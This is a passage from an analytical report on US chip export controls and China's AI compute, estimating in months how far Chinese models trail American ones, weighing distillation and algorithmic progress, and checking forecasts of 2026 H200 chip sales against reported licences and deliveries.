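The delay in capability is shorter than the delay in compute because algorithms keep improving while the country waits for chips. To get the capability delay, multiply h by the yearly improvement in algorithms. The table uses the 1.9-fold growth in IFP's forecast for China and threefold algorithmic progress.

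| Share of compute removed | Compute delay (months) | Capability delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 12.8 | 4.8 |

The same rule can therefore appear to add either a year of lead or less than five months, depending on which column an advocate quotes. Both figures are correct, but the compute delay better indicates how much AI a country can run, while the capability delay better indicates when its best model will reach a given score.

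For the 50 per cent row, the lead formula gives 3.1 months, because halving China's compute doubles the ratio and compute growing 15-fold a year doubles in that time. The delay formula gives 4.8 months because China's compute grows more slowly. The lead formula measures how much further back in America's compute history the halving would put China, while the delay formula measures how long China would take to recover the lost compute.

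The delay formula also assumes that growth continues at its old rate after the cut. Many rules block new chips but leave installed ones alone, so they slow growth. Suppose a rule stops half of the 4.2 million H100e that IFP expects China to add in a year. China starts with 4.6 million and ends with 6.7 million instead of 8.8 million, so f rises from zero to 24 per cent over the year. The formula gives a compute delay of 5 months, which is right if the rule lapses after a year. If the rule keeps blocking half of all additions, China's growth falls to about 1.5-fold a year and the delay is closer to 9 months, because China needs nearly that long to reach 8.8 million.

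### National totals and leading laboratories

A country's best model comes from one lab, so that lab's compute matters more to the capability gap than the national total. In a hypothetical example, American companies have 90 units of compute, 30 of them at the leading lab, and Chinese companies have 10 units split equally among six labs. The American advantage is 9 to 1 in total compute but 18 to 1 between the leading labs.

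| Comparison | Ratio | Months at 15-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| All American compute against all Chinese compute | 9 to 1 | 9.7 |
| Leading American laboratory against one Chinese laboratory | 18 to 1 | 12.8 |
| Leading American laboratory against all Chinese compute pooled | 3 to 1 | 4.9 |

In this example, China could cut the gap from 13 months to 5 without acquiring any more chips by giving all its compute to one laboratory. IFP's ratio of 16 compares leading laboratories in an industry that hasn't done this, so the Chinese government could lower the ratio by concentrating compute in one of them.

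Pooling would be harder than the example suggests. Chinese companies need many of their chips to serve users, and the chips are of different makes and spread across different sites. RAND calculates that matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy and require more complicated engineering. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 430,000 910Cs in 2026, so one such cluster would use most of that year's output. Huawei's Ascend data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

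Ratios for single companies can also exaggerate the gap. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Against the average of the two, the ratio would be about 20 to 1 or more, and the formula would put them over 13 months behind. But ByteDance and Alibaba are much larger, and either could produce China's best model.

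For the same reason, a national estimate of f can misstate how much a rule delays the best Chinese model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that export controls affect individual training runs less than they affect the whole ecosystem. If a rule removes a fifth of China's chips but the strongest laboratory keeps all of its own, that laboratory's next model arrives on time and weaker firms bear the whole loss. If the rule restricts the rented clusters that the strongest laboratory depends on, the delay could be far longer than the 1.5 months in the table.

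### Experiments and automated research

So far the calculation has treated chips and algorithms as separate, but a laboratory with more chips should also improve its algorithms faster. Most of the compute at AI laboratories goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Developers use many of those experiments to find better algorithms.

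Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. If the same relationship held at a compute ratio of 16 to 1, the leader would do research about four times as fast. If American algorithms improved threefold a year and Chinese ones improved at a quarter of that speed, or 1.3-fold, with no copying, the effective compute ratio would rise from 16 to about 36 after one year. The lead would grow from 12 months to about 16.

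Chinese laboratories do copy, so their algorithms improve faster than in that example. The argument against any large disadvantage is that scarcity makes laboratories inventive. Epoch AI accepts that a laboratory with few chips has more reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and that a laboratory with huge training runs loses more when an idea fails. It still thinks laboratories with more compute are more likely to find new methods, because they can test whether an idea works at scale and can pay for the best researchers. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers talent a fair objection to accounts based on compute alone, and notes that models of AI progress usually divide it into compute scaling and algorithmic progress. This division leads to two formulas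 for the lead, one assuming shared algorithms and the other assuming none are shared, which together give a range.

AI systems that do research would make algorithmic progress depend more on chips, because a company with more chips could run more of these systems. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains from such systems as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. It warned that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed fixed.

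The effect on the lead depends on who gets the speed-up. Suppose AI research raises algorithmic progress from threefold to ninefold a year in both countries. Effective compute then grows 45-fold a year, and a 16-fold compute ratio is worth 9 months of lead instead of 12. Each of those months contains more progress, though, because effective compute rises by 37 per cent a month instead of 25. The change would hurt a defender who needs a fixed number of weeks to repair software, but it would make no difference to a military planner who cares about how much stronger the leader's systems are.

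Now suppose that only American algorithms speed up. After a year the effective ratio is 48 to 1. Chinese developers, whose effective compute still grows 15-fold a year, would need about 17 months to reach the current American frontier, up from 12. But the backward-looking gap, the one analysts can measure, would still be 12 months, because Chinese models would only just have reached the level American models had when the speed-up began. Such an acceleration could therefore run for a year before it appeared in the usual comparison.

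## Checking the result against how far Chinese models trail

IFP used chip counts alone to predict a 13-month lead. Most measurements based on test scores put Chinese models four to eight months behind, or about half the predicted lead.

### How analysts measure a capability gap

An analyst measures the gap by picking a test and counting the months from when an American model first reached a given score until a Chinese model matched it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it on the ECI until May 2024, so the gap at that level was 14 months.

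Companies release models at irregular intervals, and the models seldom score exactly the same, so Epoch AI calculates the gap for every day. It takes the best Chinese score as of that day and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score on its list was 145.3, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. American models had passed that level on 16 April, when OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8, so the gap was eight months.

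With this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, then drops at once. A figure from the week of a big Chinese release will therefore be lower than an average over a year. Epoch AI's estimates of the gap range from four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Individual scores are also imprecise. The uncertainty range for DeepSeek V3.2's score runs from 141.0 to 147.2, a gap equal to about five months of American progress at the recent pace of 15 points a year.

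### Readings from 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. The nine tests covered hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI combined the results using a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. A lead of 200 points on its scale triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

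Epoch AI's scores give a smaller gap for the same month. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April, scored 151.6. American models had passed that level five months earlier, in November 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on hacking only. It found that recent open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, five to eight months behind, which fits CAISI's result.

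In July Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat the newest American models in the front-end coding tests of Arena, a site that ranks models, and Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had "all but erased" the American lead. K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American developers had released several new models.

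By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Ahmed notes, however, that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. He also cites an Epoch AI report that put China's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source | Period | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
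| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI | 4 on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine tests | About 8 |
| AISI, as Clark reports it | Mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on an estimated ECI score | 4.4 to 5.3 |
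| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |
| Epoch AI, as Ahmed reports it | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

The 6.5 months in the table is a measurement, unlike IFP's 6.5, which is its estimate of what distillation takes back.

### Why the readings differ

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, and on CAISI's it was eight months behind. CAISI committed to its list before seeing results, and two of its tests used tasks that aren't public, which makes them hard to train for. In one of these, PortBench, models rewrite software in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

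Moonshot published 35 test results for Kimi K3, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. The list included no hacking tests and little serious mathematics. Epoch AI's early results showed Kimi K3 behind a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest American models at hacking. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 does best. That explains most of the difference between the two figures scaling01 calculated for the model.

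Chinese developers may be no more prone than others to overstating their models' performance. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the research training programme SPAR, found that self-reported scores were about five percentage points higher than verified ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. Government testers have their own interests too, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, as does BIS. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suspects a political agenda and points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, whereas the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady one. But Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has also said that the gap may be widening.

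All four models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 90 per cent on its three mathematics tests, and V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on each. Scores this high can't show how far apart the models are on harder problems, so an average that includes many such tests makes the gap look smaller.

**User preferences.** Stanford University's annual AI report finds a gap of only a few per cent in user preference scores, which are based on people choosing between two models' answers. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the overall performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, and SPAR's estimates range from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent depending on the method. These small percentages can't be read as a share of ability. Preference ratings usually work like chess ratings, so a 3 per cent lead at around 1,500 points means that users prefer the better model about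 56 per cent of the time. According to Epoch AI, users also preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller version, GPT-5 mini, about 56 per cent of the time. Those two models are five to six points apart on the ECI, which is more than four months of progress.

All these measurements date a model from its public release. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese developers tend to release models as soon as they can, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

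Averaging only the levels that Chinese models have already reached leaves out the ones that are taking longest. The 14-month gap for GPT-4 became known only when a Chinese model passed it. When Epoch AI first published its comparison, no Chinese model had passed o3, so the final gap at that level was still unknown. Mythos Preview is the current example of an unmatched level. scaling01's trend lines have Chinese models matching it around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months.

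The conversion from points to months also varies. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by eight points, or four months. At 15 points a year, eight points would be more than six months. The lag was shorter because American scores rose by nearly seven points between November 2025 and February 2026, so eight points represented only a few months of progress.

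### Why compute predicts a longer gap

The unexplained difference is 13 months minus the true lead. If the lead is seven months, Chinese laboratories are getting about 3.6 times as much out of each chip as IFP's conversion assumes. If it is nine months, the figure after ChinaTalk's correction for release dates, the factor is only about 2.3. Much of the difference may therefore come from underestimating the lead.

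Distillation could supply a gain of this size. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on methods based on reinforcement learning, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In these methods, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, which takes a lot of compute because most attempts fail. A company that trains its model on a stronger model's finished answers avoids most of these failures. In one published experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's best model.

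Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation saves a compute-poor laboratory several times the compute, but less than ten times. If "several" means three to six, that saving equals five to eight months under IFP's conversion. This supports IFP's estimate of 6.5 months, but the two estimates aren't independent, because both rely on experiments with DeepSeek's R1. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington research group, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

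There is good evidence that Chinese companies collect the outputs of American models on a large scale. Wildeford and Bearman recount in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months, and the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency made a similar accusation. MiniMax alone may have gathered 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of Claude's output, though about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. CNAS adds that the outputs come from American data centres, so Chinese companies save their own chips, and that once one company has absorbed the outputs, others can distil from its model.

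This evidence shows how much data the companies took more clearly than how far the data improved their models. The counts also come mostly from Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw the practice. The strengths of Chinese models are consistent with the data having helped. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and focused on coding, where Chinese models come closest to American ones. But developers who train hard for popular coding tests would produce the same pattern without copying anybody.

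Ahmed reports that several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that they owe their progress to distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and puts the American accusation of theft in quotation marks. It defends the practice but leaves open how much it helps. Some observers outside China doubt that distillation helps as much as claimed. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that data from frontier models gives a training run an excellent start but thinks it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and pointed to Chinese research that American researchers recognise as original.

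ChinaTalk prefers the cycling term "drafting" for everything a follower gains by trailing a leader. American labs can restrict access to their models, but they can do little to stop methods from spreading through publications and gossip among researchers.

Rapid algorithmic progress is a rival explanation that requires no illicit copying. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, compared the compute behind successive models that reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. The compute needed to match a given score fell 16-fold a year on one way of averaging and 60-fold on another, and the forecast for the coming year is about 20-fold. With IFP's compute ratio, the lead formula gave 7.6 months at the 16-fold rate, and it gives 7.2 months at 20-fold and 5.8 months at 60-fold. Any of these leads would account for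 the measured gap.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that its estimate depends heavily on a few wasteful models, especially Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers used enormous compute to make up for poor methods, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them. The commenter expects that leaving them out would bring the estimate closer to earlier, far lower ones.

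The explanations also overlap, because some of the models that caught up so cheaply had learned from American outputs, but they have different implications for policy. If distillation closes most of the gap, American laboratories can reopen it by blocking access. If methods get cheaper to repeat, the gap will stay near its present size as long as the compute ratio does. ByteDance may provide a test, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to *The Imitation Trap* in AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI. If ByteDance keeps pace anyway, distillation probably matters less than IFP thinks.

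### How people misread DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering and performed almost as well as the best American models. It reportedly cost about $6 million to train, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many people concluded that China had caught up and that the chip controls had failed.

The $5.6 million figure was for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, and it calculated the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this left out its earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the extra training that turned V3 into R1, and the cost of owning the chips. V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, which at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million to buy. The widely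 quoted comparison with American spending therefore set the cost of one final training run against larger American budgets.

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, so the model shows what a capable laboratory could do with good American chips that the first version of the controls allowed. It couldn't show the effect of the 2023 rule, because companies still had the H800s they had bought and a shortage takes a year or two to affect new models.

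Part of V3's efficiency was ordinary progress. Epoch AI estimates that V3 used about 3.4 × 10^24 operations and that GPT-4, 21 months earlier, used about 2.1 × 10^25, or six times as many. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a developer in December 2024 should have needed about a seventh of GPT-4's compute to match it. DeepSeek beat that trend, because the March 2025 update of V3 scored more than ten ECI points above GPT-4. The advance was real, but much smaller than the market reaction implied.

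Chips can still matter when models are efficient, because a laboratory that gets more from each chip would gain more from having extra ones. DeepSeek probably had too few chips to meet demand for R1.

### Money, talent, strategy and the controls

A seven-month gap could exist without chip controls. The French company Mistral has never faced them, yet its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on the ECI, below the 139.3 that R1 had scored four months earlier. Plentiful chips don't guarantee a lead over Chinese models either. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much training compute as R1, but it scored slightly lower, at 138.7. The comparison is unfair to Grok 3, because R1 reasons at length before answering and that version of Grok 3 did not, but chips don't explain that difference.

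Talent probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. 80,000 Hours says that more and more of those who studied in China are staying there to work. American labs still pay more, though, and probably employ more of the very best researchers.

Strategy could matter more than chips. AI Under Heaven observes that Chinese equivalents tend to arrive four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic releases something new, and argues that companies have organised themselves around following. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, warned in 2024 that without more originality China would "forever be a follower". Zhang banned distillation for a similar reason, saying it can close the gap but makes it hard to pull ahead. A company that aims to copy the leader cheaply will trail by about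 as long as copying takes, whatever chips it has.

A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that the chip shortage was one reason some labs distilled from Claude instead of building their own training systems. If so, the controls widened the gap by limiting chips but also narrowed it by encouraging distillation, and the measured gap reflects only the net effect.

Money is the hardest factor to separate from the controls, because both affect how many chips a company has. The table uses the lead formula to show how much the result depends on the ratio assumed for a world without controls. It compares that ratio with IFP's 16 to 1 and converts the difference into months at 15-fold annual growth.

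| Assumption about a world without controls | Compute ratio | Months of lead due to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chips follow each company's revenue | 30 to 1 | 0 |
| Chips follow planned investment by large cloud companies | 7.5 to 1 | 3.4 |
| Chinese companies buy half as many as American ones | 2 to 1 | 9.2 |

The revenue row compares average revenue per company. China's six leading AI companies together bring in about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This understates how much Chinese companies can spend on chips, since Alibaba and ByteDance can also draw on their other businesses. The investment row is probably a better guide, but Chinese companies may plan to spend less because they know they can't buy the best chips. The 2-to-1 row is simply a generous guess.

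Even with the right row, we couldn't tell how far the measured gap would shrink without controls. A follower gains less from copying as it catches up, because there is less left to learn, and distillation alone can't make its model better than the one it learns from. Removing nine months' worth of compute disadvantage might therefore shorten a seven-month gap by much less than seven months.

The events of autumn 2026 won't settle the question quickly, because American laboratories tightened their defences against distillation shortly before the rule on rented chips took effect. Anthropic says its measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the gap widens in 2027, people will credit either the defences or the rule, depending on which policy they prefer. The release delays that Reuters has reported at Zhipu AI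 since the rule also have more than one possible cause.

Comparing Chinese companies with each other would be more informative than measuring the national gap. ByteDance depends heavily on rented chips and has given up distilling from outside models. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips and reportedly has trouble with the new defences against distillation. If ByteDance's models fall behind in 2027 and DeepSeek's don't, the rule on rented chips is the likelier cause. If only DeepSeek's fall behind, the likelier cause is the defences against distillation. With only two companies, a single bad training run at either could produce the same pattern.

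## A worked case: permitting H200 sales in 2026

The November 2026 rule on rented chips is too recent to judge, but the rule permitting sales of Nvidia's H200 to China took effect in January 2026. Several analysts published forecasts of its effect, which can now be checked against ten months of events.

### The terms

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS published the terms the next month. Officials review applications case by case, and a chip's sales to China are capped at half its American sales, counted from its first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. The exporter must also certify that no military-linked or blacklisted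 user will have access to them and that the sale won't delay American orders.

The testing lets the government charge for the sales. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips sent to an American laboratory count as imports, and Trump set a 25 per cent tariff on them. CNAS thought this might get round the constitutional ban on taxing exports. It assumed that the administration would approve only the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X, because no other chips fall under both the rule and the tariff. It doubted that exporters could police the users, because a Chinese buyer can resell chips or rent them out, and it noted that the administration could raise the cap at any time.

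### How many chips the cap allowed

Nvidia doesn't publish its H200 sales, so analysts had to estimate the cap. CNAS did it in four steps.

1. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. CNAS took two million of these to be H200s.
2. About 85 per cent went to American users, or 1.7 million.
3. Half of that is 850,000.
4. The same calculation for AMD's chip adds the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s, for a total of 890,000.

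IFP started from nearly the same sales figure but assumed that 75 per cent went to American users, which gave about 817,000 chips. It allowed for up to a million in case the sales data were too low. CNAS's 85 per cent is the better assumption because it is America's share of compute outside China, and Nvidia couldn't legally sell the H200 in China before the rule. Neither group expected the cap to grow much, because American buyers had moved on to Blackwell chips.

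### The forecasts

In December 2025, before BIS published the terms, the Institute for Progress modelled unlimited H200 sales. It estimated how much more AI compute the United States would get than China from chips made in 2026, measured in both 8-bit arithmetic and the 4-bit arithmetic that favours Blackwells.

| Scenario | American advantage, 8-bit | American advantage, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
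| Unlimited H200 sales, most cautious case | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, most aggressive case | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

The Institute for Progress assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as it had earlier estimated they would spend on Blackwells. Each dollar would buy 70 per cent as much 8-bit training compute as it would on Blackwells, and Beijing would add up to $15 billion in subsidies.

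The rule that BIS then issued caps H200 sales, so the figures for unlimited sales don't apply to it. American production in 2026 should be 16 to 24 million H100e, depending on how many H100s a B300 is worth. For the American advantage to be only four times, China would have to get 4 to 6 million H100e, mostly as H200s, and that many H200s would be several times the cap. Adding 890,000 H200s to China's supply in the no-exports scenario would reduce the 8-bit advantage from 21 times to about 10 or 12 times.

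Other forecasters reached very different multiples for nearly the same number of chips because they compared the cap with different estimates of Chinese production. CNAS estimated that 890,000 chips would be more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026, while IFP estimated that a million would be about four times Chinese output that year. Using Epoch AI's later estimate of 880,000 H100e for Huawei, the cap is about equal to domestic production.

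*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, forecast that sales at the cap would raise China's total processing power by over 250 per cent relative to its projected 2026 baseline. For 890,000 chips to have that effect, the baseline must be below about 360,000 H200s. That is close to CNAS's estimate of one year's Chinese production (390,000) and about a ninth of the 3.1 million H100e that Chinese companies could already use at the end of 2025. The 890,000 chips would increase that stock by 29 per cent.

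Erich Grunewald, who had worked on the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to supply about 60 per cent of that, Huawei's home production about 25 per cent, and smuggling and chips secretly made abroad the rest. The H200 share comes to roughly 440,000 to 670,000 chips, well below the cap. He left out rented chips, so the H200's share would be smaller in a count of everything Chinese companies can use.

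None of these forecasts was in months, but the delay formula can convert them. By late 2026 Chinese companies had access to about 4.6 million H100e, very few of them H200s. An H200 counts as one H100e, so selling the full cap would have raised the total to about 5.5 million. If China's compute grows 1.9-fold and algorithms improve threefold each year, those H200s would have brought China's compute forward by 3.3 months and its best models by 1.2 months.

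The effect on frontier training could be larger, because Chinese laboratories prefer Nvidia's chips for training. ChinaTalk counts 1.2 million H100e in large rented clusters, and 890,000 H200s in clusters of similar size would add 74 per cent to that. The same formula gives a capability gain of nearly four months. This is an upper limit, because the 1.2 million excludes large clusters inside China.

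### Whether sales to China cost American buyers chips

The rule requires exporters to promise that sales to China won't reduce American supply, but BIS published no method for checking those promises. IFP proposed one, with separate tests for chips already in stock and chips not yet made.

For chips in stock, IFP asked whether any American customer would buy them at the price offered to China. The evidence was mixed. Combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia had 700,000 unsold H200s. But the rental price of an H200 rose over 2025 from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00, so people still wanted to use them. Chinese buyers reportedly paid about $27,000 per chip, while online sellers in the United States asked $30,000 to $34,000. Large American customers may already pay less than either price, so IFP concluded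 that BIS would need to see private order books to find out.

IFP would count a sale as displacing American supply if even one American buyer lost out. That is a sensible reading of the rule, which forbids "any delay", but it doesn't measure the size of the loss. American sales were down to a few thousand chips a week, so the loss from selling old stock was probably small.

New production, however, could displace chips made for Americans. IFP set three conditions for this: the H200 must share an input with those chips, the input must be scarce, and it would otherwise probably go to American orders. IFP found all three very likely in 2026. The H200 and the Blackwell B200 use the same kind of high-bandwidth memory, and the three main suppliers had sold all they could make that year. An H200 needs six stacks of it and a B200 needs eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s could supply 75,000 B200s.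 A B200 has about 2.3 times the H200's 8-bit speed, so each H200 made for China could reduce American compute by about 1.7 H200s' worth.

That is a maximum, because it assumes that suppliers can't make more memory. But there is some direct evidence that the two products compete. Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing's approval and moved the factory capacity to its newest chips, Vera Rubin.

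The United States can lose more compute than China gains and still lose little of its lead. The 250,000 new H200s would have deprived American buyers of at most about 425,000 H100e, around 1 per cent of American compute if that total is nine times China's, or roughly 41 million H100e. Had all the chips reached China, its total would have risen by 5 per cent. Most of the change in the compute ratio therefore comes from China's gain, and displacement adds about a fifth to that effect. CNAS notes that sales to China can also delay orders from American allies, which the rule ignores.

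### Orders, licences and deliveries

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP, so demand did not limit sales. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* cites figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Companies applied to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. That is within 2 per cent of CNAS's estimate of the cap, which suggests that officials licensed nearly all the sales the rule allowed.

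The Trump administration did not distribute the licences evenly. Tencent got the 150,000 chips it requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The 272,000 total covers Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all now on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* refers to shipments in its title, but reports that nobody knew how many of the approved chips had gone to China.

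Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to send the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200s before the Lunar New Year holiday, if Beijing agreed. Chinese customs blocked the chip in January 2026, and officials told companies to buy it only when necessary. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a commentary hostile to the controls, says the two governments also made conflicting demands, with Washington requiring the chips to stay in China and Beijing wanting companies to use any new Nvidia chips abroad. In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had recorded no revenue from H200 sales to China. By May about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy the chips, but none had received any.

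Beijing relented a little in July, when Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should run finished models on Chinese chips where possible. In November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Small numbers had also come in through intermediaries.

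On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping to China its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. She gave no reason, according to Mathur (2026) in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Nobody has published a count of deliveries, but Nvidia's accounts allow a rough upper estimate. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. In the previous quarter, sales to China were under 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so they can't have been much above $1 billion, or about 40,000 chips. At that price, the two quarters total about 130,000 H200s at most. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out that the $2.4 billion also covers other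 Hopper products, which would lower the number of H200s. A lower average price would raise it.

Some of those chips may not have reached the mainland, since Nvidia may have booked sales of chips that are still in Hong Kong. If "several" companies means three to six, the reported deliveries total 30,000 to 60,000. The best estimate is therefore that between 30,000 and 130,000 H200s had been delivered by mid-November. AMD's deliveries are unknown.

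| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| H200s ordered by Chinese companies | Over 2 million | January 2026 |
| Licences requested, H200 and MI325X | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Licences approved, H200 and MI325X | 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| H200 imports Beijing was reportedly ready to allow | Under 200,000 | July 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
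| H200s delivered to the mainland | 30,000 to 130,000 | Mid-November 2026 |

Even 130,000 H200s add only 3 per cent to China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents. They bring its compute forward by about 16 days and its best models forward by about six days, according to the delay formula. The forecast based on the cap was about seven times too high.

Factories may also have given up Blackwell production to make H200s that now sit unused in Hong Kong. To the extent that happened, the rule reduced the United States' compute without adding to China's.

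### Allowing for Beijing's response

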